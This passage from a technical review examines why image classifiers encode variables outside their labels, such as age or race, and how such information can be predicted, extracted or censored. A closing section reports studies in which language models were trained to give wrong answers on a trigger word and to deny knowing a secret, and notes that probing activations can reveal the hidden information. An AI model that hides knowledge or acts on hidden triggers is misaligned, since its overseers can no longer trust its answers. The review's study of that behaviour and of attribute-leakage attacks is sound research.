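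Their evidence from deep networks is less direct. They trained new networks on ImageNet to reproduce the representations of CLIP, the network trained on captioned images. With linear classifiers on top, a ResNet-50 trained this way was nearly as accurate as CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs (69.9 against 70.4 per cent). On five collections of unusual or differently styled pictures, it averaged 31.6 per cent and CLIP averaged 39.4. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could anything else that makes the imitation less reliable on unfamiliar pictures.

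They also found that units in the trained networks responded more selectively to particular classes than units in random networks did. In the theory, this selectivity leads to contamination. But units in the later blocks of the ResNet and all the blocks of a transformer were already much more active on some classes than others before training. Selectivity may therefore be common in deep networks, but finding it in those blocks is not evidence that training created it. These networks also learned to imitate representations rather than predict labels.

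In the closest test of a classifier, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 photographs with a brick-red border that had no connection to the label. They then made images of the patterns that the network's filters respond to. These images contained more red than those from a network trained on the original photographs, which suggests that the border affected the filters. However, if every photograph had the same border, as the description implies, the border was not a variable that a probe could predict.

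Another of their experiments did use a probe, on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They trained a ResNet-50 to name the objects in the first three styles, then fitted a linear probe to predict style. The probe misclassified only 1.02 per cent of new pictures. The error rate was 0.19 per cent with a CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.06 per cent with a CLIP transformer.

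Zhang and colleagues emphasise the difference between the networks. They conjecture that training on very diverse data keeps unrelated features but represents them in a more linear form that interferes less with the core features. The 1 per cent error is more striking as evidence of what a classifier encodes, because the labels named only objects. But the study had no untrained baseline, and a sketch looks so unlike a photograph that random layers might do almost as well.

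None of these experiments shows that contamination made a background variable easier to decode during training. A direct test could add a patch to each picture, with brightness that varies independently of the label. The brightness would range from 0 to 1 in one version and from −1 to 1, with an average of zero, in another. If contamination is responsible, training should increase the network's weight on the patch only in the first version, and the increase should disappear in a linear network. Probing before and after training would show whether the extra weight made the brightness easier to decode.

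Contamination also does not easily explain the X-ray result. The ImageNet network was never trained on X-rays, so it could not have accumulated weight on features found only in them. It could have accumulated weight on more general features, such as brightness or fine texture, but nobody has tested whether these explain the race probe's success.

### The identifiability theorem

The theorem of Reizinger and colleagues, introduced earlier as a version of the argument from uncertain labels, can also seem to show that training produces the variables as a by-product. They write that solving "an (almost) arbitrary classification task" is enough to recover the variables behind the data. If so, a network trained to sort pictures in almost any way should encode size, position and everything else that varies.

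The theorem belongs to a field that studies identifiability, which asks when data and a training objective determine the hidden variables up to some simple transformation. As before, the classes are equally common, and the hidden variables z of each class c scatter around a typical value v_c with concentration κ. The full theorem adds these assumptions:

- The list z has d numbers and length 1 as a vector, so it lies on a sphere. Each v_c also has length 1, so it is a direction.
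- The probability density of z within class c is proportional to exp(κ v_c · z).
- The image changes continuously with z, and different values of z always produce different images.
- The differences between the class directions cover all d dimensions.
- The encoder is continuous and outputs d numbers.

At the lowest possible loss, the representation is then an invertible linear function of z. For any two classes c and c′, the difference between the network's scores is κ (v_c − v_c′) · z.

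Suppose there are two hidden variables, κ is 1, and three classes have the typical directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Call these classes A, B and C. For an image with z = (0.6, 0.8), the equations require

score A − score C = 2z₁ = 1.2

score B − score C = z₁ + z₂ = 1.4

Halving 1.2 gives z₁ = 0.6, and subtracting that from 1.4 gives z₂ = 0.8. The scores are linear functions of the representation, so a linear probe can do the same calculation for any image.

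Suppose the typical values lie on a line instead, at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0). Three points on a line cannot all lie on a circle, but *Complete or Sparse* extends the theorem to hidden variables that need not lie on a sphere. With these values, the difference between any two scores is a multiple of z₁, so the loss does not require the network to encode the second variable. Adding more classes along the same line would not change this.

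If z₁ is the size of an object and z₂ is its horizontal position, these three classes differ in typical size but not in typical position, so training only has to recover size.

### Does the theorem cover label-orthogonal variables?

The example suggests that a hidden variable must have a different average in at least two classes. The theorem's assumptions imply this in general, though the paper does not give the argument. The average of z within class c is a positive multiple of v_c, and the multiple is the same for all classes. If a hidden variable had the same average in every class, as it would if it were independent of the label, every v_c would have the same value for that variable, so their differences could not span all d dimensions, which the assumptions require them to do.

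The same argument applies to any weighted sum of the hidden variables. If a label-orthogonal variable of this kind exists, the theorem's assumptions fail, so the theorem never covers one.

A nonlinear combination can avoid this restriction. For example, if four classes have typical directions north, east, south and west on a circle, V can be how close z lies to the nearest diagonal. Rotating the circle by 90 degrees moves each class onto the next but leaves V unchanged, so V has the same distribution in every class and is label-orthogonal. The representation determines z completely, so it must still contain V.

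However, a linear probe cannot decode V. Opposite points on the circle are equally close to a diagonal and equally common, so the average representation is zero for every value of V. The theorem guarantees that label-orthogonal variables of this type are present, but not that they are linearly decodable. It concerns variables that affect the label probabilities, so it belongs with the explanation that non-target variables are useful.

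The assumptions also exclude labels that the image determines with certainty. Under the theorem's distribution, every class has some chance of producing any value of z. If one class has probability 1, the log-odds become infinite and the equations no longer determine the hidden variables.

### Tests of the theorem

In their simulations with five hidden variables, Reizinger and colleagues also varied the distribution within each class. Linear probes recovered 99.6 per cent of the variance for a normal distribution, but 85.4 per cent for a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values. With 10 classes instead of 100, the probes recovered 97.5 per cent. The result therefore holds under some departures from the assumptions.

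Recovery fell only slightly even when they replaced up to 80 per cent of the labels with random ones. Random replacement moves the best scores closer together, although they argue that it should not change them. With two classes and 80 per cent replacement, for example, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The robustness is an experimental finding that their theorem does not predict.

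Their tests on DisLib, a benchmark of simple image collections with known properties, are harder to connect to the theorem. An earlier table gave results for position, size and elevation. Further results include two of the training targets, again as correlations between the true and predicted values:

| Collection and property | Pixels | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes 3D, horizontal viewing angle | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
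| smallNORB, camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| MPI 3D, object category (target) | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Cars 3D, car (target) | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The fully connected network encoded the camera's elevation over the cars (correlation 0.87) more readably than the car's identity. This comparison is only suggestive, because correlation is a poor measure for identities, which have no natural order. But the networks clearly encoded these properties well.

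The theorem does not explain why. Viewing angle and elevation are label-orthogonal in these collections, like position in dSprites, so the theorem does not cover them. Random layers might also have made them easier to read than they were in the pixels.

The tests on real photographs described earlier did include untrained networks. The tests used ImageNet-X, human annotations of how individual ImageNet photographs differ from typical ones. Reizinger and colleagues balanced the examples of each annotation so that chance accuracy was 50 per cent. For the pixel baseline, they used a random linear map to compress the 150,528 numbers in each picture to 2,048.

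They tested 17 properties on five representations (two trained networks, with their untrained versions and the pixels as baselines) and corrected for the 85 comparisons. Fewer properties could be read from the baselines than from the trained networks, which is better evidence than the DisLib results that training on categories makes non-target properties easier to read.

It is still not evidence for the theorem in particular. The significance tests compared each representation with chance and did not compare the trained networks with the untrained ones. The ten repetitions also drew on the same photographs, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Some kinds of object probably have unusual poses or backgrounds more often than others, so the category labels may carry part of the information. Reizinger and colleagues note that the annotated properties are unlikely to be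 the true hidden variables.

### Extensions since 2025

A later paper, *Complete or Sparse*, shows that a layer can be too narrow to represent the hidden variables linearly. If the label depends on more combinations of hidden variables than the layer has units, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In simulations with eight such combinations, a nonlinear encoder had a lower loss than a linear one when the layer had two, four or six units. With eight or ten units, both came close to the best possible loss. So if a linear probe fails to find a variable in a narrow layer, that is weak evidence that the network has discarded it.

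Linear recovery also leaves the variables mixed together. *DSReg* (2026), which concerns self-supervised networks, points out that rotating a representation can mix an object's position with the lighting without affecting the network's predictions. A linear probe can undo the rotation and still recover both variables, but changing a single unit to move the object would also change the lighting.

*Complete or Sparse* gives conditions under which each unit encodes only one variable. The units' outputs must be non-negative, there must be as many units as variables, and training must favour small activations. In its simulations, networks whose units had non-negative outputs gradually reached this arrangement, and the others did not.

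*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats the "true" hidden variables as reference points chosen by the modeller. On this reading, an identifiability theorem determines a family of equivalent structures rather than one correct set of concepts. It therefore cannot show whether a network must recover a property that interests a researcher, such as race or the outcome of a throw.

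### Comparing the explanations

The three explanations can all be true of one network, for different variables or at different layers. They predict different results when a researcher changes the training or the architecture. In the table, "by-product" means feature contamination, and the identifiability theorem counts as an argument from usefulness.

| Condition | Already readable | Useful for the label | By-product | Tests so far |
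|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The variable is at least as decodable as after training | It is less decodable, unless it was already easy to read | The network puts less weight on it, but it may be just as decodable | Colour in shape classifiers fits the first prediction. Position in cluttered scenes does not. |
| More varied training data | No gain in decodability | A gain if the network has to allow for the variation | Unrelated features remain and become more linear, according to a conjecture by Zhang and colleagues | Varying objects' positions made position easier to decode in middle layers and harder in the last two. The CLIP comparison changed too many things at once to test the conjecture. |
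| Linear network | The variable can survive training | A gain only if linear layers can make the variable easier to read | No weight accumulates | Simulations confirm the by-product prediction for weights, but did not measure decodability. |
| Noise-free labels | No change | The uncertain-label argument no longer applies, but the variable may still be a step towards the label | Contamination still occurs | In Sevetlidis's experiment, a probe for the level scored 48 per cent with uncertain labels and 31 per cent with certain ones. Contamination occurred in simulations with noise-free labels. |
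| Late layers | The variable fades, and complete neural collapse would remove it | A step towards the label can fade, but a variable that changes the label's probability must remain | The variable can remain in the last hidden layer and affect the scores | Several deep networks show fading. The effect of a by-product on the scores has support from theory and small simulations only. |

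## Predicting and limiting what a new classifier will contain

Developers may want to know before training whether a classifier will encode a sensitive variable such as age or race. No known method can list the variables a probe will find from the dataset and architecture alone. But a few checks can predict them better than a guess, and some also suggest ways to keep a variable out.

### What to check before training

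| Check | Expect the variable to be readable if | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability before training | A probe can read it from the starting weights | Good for simple properties, but misses variables that training builds |
| Variation in the training data | The network has to allow for many kinds of example | Weak, with few direct tests |
| Label uncertainty | The variable changes how likely each label is | Firm in theory, with few tests on real data |
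| Layer | The probe reads a middle layer rather than the last | Fair for deep networks, but depends on the variable |
| Class separation | The loss leaves examples of one class spread out | Good for finer classes, untested for label-orthogonal variables |

Probing the network before training is probably the most useful check. Hermann and Lampinen recommend it as a way to predict, with little compute, which features a network might use. The probe should be run on the network with the weights that training will start from, which are often pretrained. If the variable can already be decoded, the trained network will probably still encode it, though perhaps less clearly.

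A low score is less informative, because training can make a variable such as an object's position in clutter easier to read. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with binary strings, a probe recovered single input digits with about 80 per cent accuracy even when they were useless for the task. Unused combinations of digits were hard to recover. A developer can therefore be more confident that a classifier will retain simple properties than that it will develop complicated ones.

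The evidence on varied training data is less direct. Song and Shmatikov trained one gender classifier on photographs of 50 people and another on the same number of photographs of 500 people. The first classifier's representations stayed closer to those of the randomly initialized network. Song and Shmatikov conjecture that more complex data forces a network to learn more general features. But they compared only the overall similarity of the representations, so the experiment does not show that either network encoded more variables than the other.

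For label uncertainty, a developer could have several people label the same examples and check whether their disagreement depends on the variable. If it does, a network that predicts the right probabilities has to represent the variable. Stadler and colleagues chose subjective labels, such as smiling, for this reason, but did not compare them with labels that are certain.

A developer could crudely remove information from the last layer by choosing a different loss, though the earlier layers would keep most of it. Kornblith and colleagues found that 92.8 per cent of activations in the last hidden layer were non-zero with cross-entropy, compared with fewer than 25 per cent with squared error. Squared error also made car models hardest to decode.

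Accuracy on the target is a poor substitute for measuring class separation. Kornblith and colleagues found that data augmentation improved accuracy without changing separation much. With cross-entropy, separation peaked early in training and then fell, so it may also depend on when training stops.

### Will a gender classifier encode age?

In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) trained a gender classifier on photographs of film actors. They started from a network pretrained to recognise faces, froze its five convolutional layers and trained the layers above them.

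Most of the checks suggest that this classifier would encode age. Its starting weights came from face recognition, so they probably responded to many details of a face. The photographs covered a wide range of ages, and the loss was ordinary cross-entropy, which leaves classes relatively spread out. The labels also carried some information about age, because the women in the collection tended to be younger than the men. Label uncertainty is the only check that gives little reason to expect age, since the network classified gender with 99 per cent accuracy.

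Alvi and colleagues did find age in the representation. They also trained networks on three other targets and tested what classifiers could read from each one. The figures in brackets are for the network's own target:

| Training target | Age | Gender | Ancestral origin | Pose of the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.70 | (0.99) | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Pose of the head | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.88 | (0.84) |
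| Ancestral origin | 0.58 | 0.99 | (0.94) | 0.56 |
| Age | (0.79) | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Age was almost as readable from the network trained on pose as from the one trained on gender, and gender was readable with 99 per cent accuracy from all four networks. The gender labels were therefore probably not the main source of the age information. The shared face-recognition layers are a more likely source, but to confirm this, Alvi and colleagues would have had to test the pretrained network before training it further.

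The published chance level for age is 0.08, which implies 12 or 13 age bands. But the paper counts a prediction as correct if it is within one band of the true age. If this rule applied here, always guessing a middle band would be right about a quarter of the time. An accuracy of 0.70 is well above chance either way.

Whether the network uses age depends heavily on the labels. Alvi and colleagues trained another gender classifier only on women of 30 or under and men of 40 or over. On a balanced test set it was right 70 per cent of the time, and it often classified older people as men and younger people as women. A classifier trained with the ages reversed was right 62 per cent of the time. A developer who knew about the imbalance could have predicted this kind of error.

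The developer could not have predicted the figure of 0.70, or whether the gender training would make age more or less readable than it was in the pretrained network. If the classifier were trained from random weights, we would still expect age to be readable above chance, because wrinkles and grey hair change the pixels. We don't know how far above chance it would be, or whether a linear probe would be enough to read it.

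Results can also vary between training runs. Hermann and Lampinen compared the representations of networks trained on the same task from different starting weights. The average correlation was 0.62 for networks trained on shape and 0.41 for those trained on texture, so one network's representations may poorly predict another's when the target is hard to learn. Probing is also limited to variables that someone has thought to label.

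### From an encoded variable to a capability

A gender classifier that encodes age cannot report anyone's age, because its only outputs are scores for gender. To turn the variable into a capability, someone has to build a readout, which takes labelled examples and access to the network. Something must then act on the result. The studies of face classifiers give an idea of what the readout requires:

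| Aim | Access needed | Labelled photographs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer race from a gender classifier | Representations and use of the encoder | About 9,000 | 62% accuracy, against 43% for guessing |
| Infer identity from a gender classifier | Representations and use of the encoder | About 30,000 | 34% accuracy, against 1% for guessing |
| Infer other attributes from classifiers of features such as smiling | Representations, labels and use of the encoder | About 2,600 | For every classifier, at least one attribute leaked more than the network's utility |
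| Retrain a gender classifier to identify people | The network's weights | 1,200 to 1,500 | 7 points more accurate than training from scratch |

The first, second and fourth rows come from Song and Shmatikov, and the third from Stadler and colleagues. The photograph counts follow from the dataset sizes and the shares the researchers used.

None of these methods would work for someone who sees only the classifier's answer, "male" or "female". Someone with thousands of labelled photographs could usually train a race or age classifier directly. The encoded variable matters most when a person can see the representation but not the photograph, or has few labelled examples.

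A variable can also affect a network's behaviour without a readout if the network already uses it. The gender classifiers trained on young women and older men did not output age, but age still changed their answers. A developer therefore needs to check separately who could read the variable and whether it affects the existing output.

### Training a variable out

Song and Shmatikov tested two methods of censoring, which means training a network so that its representation hides a chosen attribute. In the adversarial method, a second network called a discriminator tries to predict the attribute s from the representation z. The encoder and last layer learn to predict the label y while making the discriminator fail. They minimise the average of

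γ log p(s | z) − log p(y | z)

while the discriminator maximises its own success, log p(s | z). The constant γ sets the importance of hiding the attribute.

The information-theoretic method has no discriminator. It adds a penalty for information about the attribute to the information bottleneck objective described earlier, and aims to maximise

I(z; y) − β I(z; x) − λ I(z; s)

where x is the input.

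The table shows how accurately the attack inferred each attribute. The figures in brackets show how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost on its own task.

| Dataset and attribute | Guessing (%) | No censoring (%) | Adversarial (%) | Information-theoretic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 (0.2) | 53.3 (2.2) |
| FaceScrub, identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 (0.9) | 10.6 (1.1) |
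| Places365, type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 (0.6) | 2.3 (1.6) |
| Health, age range | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 (4.2) | 26.6 (1.7) |
| Yelp, author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 (1.0) | – |
| Twitter, author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 (18.3) | – |
| PIPA, same photo | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 (25.3) | 82.0 (47.7) |

Both methods made race harder to infer with a small loss of accuracy on the main task, but more than half of the attack's advantage over guessing remained. On Twitter and PIPA, the networks became much worse at their own tasks. Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot suppress overlearned attributes. That conclusion is too strong for Places365, where the information-theoretic method brought the attack close to guessing and lowered the network's accuracy by 1.6 points.

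When Song and Shmatikov increased the censoring strength, γ, race became easier to infer, possibly because the discriminator dominated training.

The effect of censoring also depended on the layer. Censoring the last hidden layer of the FaceScrub gender classifier lowered its accuracy by less than one point, but someone retraining the classifier to identify people still got an advantage of up to 7 points from its middle layers. Censoring the first layer at half strength removed nearly all of this advantage and lowered gender accuracy by 1.7 points. Censoring it at full strength lowered gender accuracy by 45 points.

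Information may still be present in a representation after an attack fails to recover it. Song and Shmatikov trained a further model that recovered some of what censoring had hidden. They also found more leakage than an earlier study that had tested censored representations with logistic regression, a weaker classifier than the discriminator used in training.

This makes it hard to judge the more impressive results of Alvi and colleagues. They trained a network so that classifiers for the other variables would give every answer equal probability. The accuracy of predicting age from the gender classifier fell from 0.70 to 0.12, while the classifier's accuracy on gender stayed at 0.99. In nine of twelve pairs of target and hidden variables, accuracy on the hidden variable ended within five points of the published chance level. However, the scores appear to come from the same classifiers that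 the network was trained to confuse, and a new, stronger classifier might have recovered more.

*TEMPER* (2026) applies a stricter test to methods for hiding gender and ethnicity in face-recognition networks. It trains several kinds of attacker after the removal method is final and reports the most successful one. Before any removal, an attacker that compared each face with its nearest neighbours was best at recovering gender, and a neural network was best at recovering ethnicity, so a developer who tried only one kind could have underestimated the leakage.

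Censoring one attribute may leave others exposed. For each of their 12 tasks, Stadler and colleagues censored the attribute that leaked most. That attribute became harder to infer, but the leakage of at least one other attribute always exceeded the network's utility. Censoring also requires labelled examples in which the attribute varies, so Song and Shmatikov could not have censored race in the gender classifiers they trained on faces of a single race.

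### Penalising everything outside a list

A developer can name what the representation may contain instead of what to hide. Concept bottleneck models partly do this by training each component of the representation to predict a named concept, such as an object's colour. But *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that this training does not stop a component from carrying other information.

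One method penalizes the squared distance between each part of the representation and a value set by its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the value is +3 for yes and −3 for no. If two images share the concept but differ in some other way, any difference between their representations adds to the penalty.

To measure what remained, they trained classifiers to predict a nuisance variable (one outside the list) from the concepts alone, then from the concepts and the representation together. The score is the share of the variable's uncertainty that the representation removes beyond what the concepts do. These are the results for an ordinary classifier, a concept bottleneck model and two strengths of the penalty:

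| Measure (%) | Ordinary classifier | Concept bottleneck | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, orientation | 42.7 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MPI3D, vertical position | 11.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, other attributes | 19.8 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 |
| Task accuracy, Shapes3D | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Task accuracy, MPI3D | 100.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
| Task accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

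The network's task was to name an object's shape in the simple images of Shapes3D. The weak penalty removed all measurable information about orientation without reducing accuracy. This is good evidence that a developer can sometimes keep out a variable that is irrelevant to the task with little loss of accuracy.

The strong penalty nearly destroyed performance on both collections of simple images. Shape was not among the listed concepts, and they predicted it poorly, so the penalty removed information the network needed for its task.

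On CIFAR-10 photographs, even the strong penalty had little effect on the nuisance variables, all of which correlate with the type of object. The method also needs concept labels for the training images, which may cost more to collect than the task labels.

### Do models hold hidden knowledge?

Some AI safety researchers take such results as evidence that models hold knowledge beyond their task, which testing their outputs would miss. Chereddy drew this conclusion from the bowling study and argued for oversight of models' internal mechanisms. Researchers in a field with a similar aim, called eliciting latent knowledge, look for patterns in a model's activations that track the truth even when its output is unreliable.

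The concern is reasonable because testing a network's outputs cannot fully reveal what it contains, and some networks use variables absent from their labels, such as an object's location in a cluttered picture.

Chereddy describes work by Mallen and colleagues (2023), who trained language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Probes on the middle layers could often still find the correct answer. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use a secret, such as a particular word, while denying that they knew it. They then compared methods of uncovering the secret, some of which examined activations while others used only outputs.

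The main objection is that a variable can be decodable without being learned, since even networks with random weights can encode colour perfectly. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a variable unless the variable became easier to decode during training, the probe works in new settings and the network uses the variable. The bowling study did not establish any of these.

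This objection applies less to the language-model experiments, because the models were known to use the information. The experiments show that examining activations can help uncover information that is missing from a model's answers. But because the researchers deliberately put that information into the models, it remains unclear how often ordinary training produces such hidden knowledge, especially in a classifier that has no way to express it.

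In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether a network can have one skill without others, partly because narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities. They used an artificial task in which a network reports whether the number of ones among certain binary digits is odd or even. Four simple versions of the task used four digits each, and a combined version used all 16.

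None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined version learned it within two billion examples, but 27 of 40 did when the training also included the simple versions. The successful networks probably learned the four simple answers first and then combined them. Some narrow skills may therefore be practical to learn only through broader training, which also teaches the network other skills.

Michaud and colleagues then tried to remove unwanted skills by pruning (deleting units). They trained networks on two families of these tasks and pruned the units that mattered least for one family. After a little retraining, the networks could often recover some performance on the other family, because the two skills shared units. The amount of sharing varied with the random starting weights.

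A penalty that pushed whole units' weights towards zero worked better. In the example they examined, the researchers trained the model further with this penalty on only the wanted task. They could not recover the unwanted skill afterwards, however many units they pruned.

These results support the claim that skills are hard to separate, but they do not show that narrow labels create hidden skills, because all the skills in the artificial task were training targets. Michaud and colleagues also narrowed a digit classifier and a language model, but did not test whether either had lost its other skills. They describe the artificial task as contrived and note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad range of text.

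### From small classifiers to large general models

Many of the classifiers in these studies are tiny by current standards. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifiers, for example, were given photographs of only 50 by 50 pixels. Kornblith and colleagues used larger networks but limited their conclusions to moderately sized models and datasets. They suggested that larger datasets with more varied labels might reduce the conflict between accuracy on the target and usefulness for other tasks.

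The training task may matter more than size. A gender classifier chooses between two answers, so most properties of a photograph do not help it. A language model learns to predict every kind of text, and almost any property of a text can help with some prediction. Finding such a property in a language model's activations is therefore less surprising, and calling it unrelated to the training task makes little sense.

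A variable encoded by a language model is also easier to turn into a capability. The model can express many of its variables in words, so a user may only need to ask a question, whereas extracting age from a gender classifier would take thousands of labelled examples and access to its activations. The difficulty of extracting age from a gender classifier is therefore not evidence that it would be hard to extract from a general model.

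The distinction between small classifiers and general models is becoming less clear. Michaud and colleagues observe that developers typically make specialised models by fine-tuning general ones. A classifier made this way starts with whatever the general model encodes, so a developer would need to probe the general model before predicting what training on the new labels will add.
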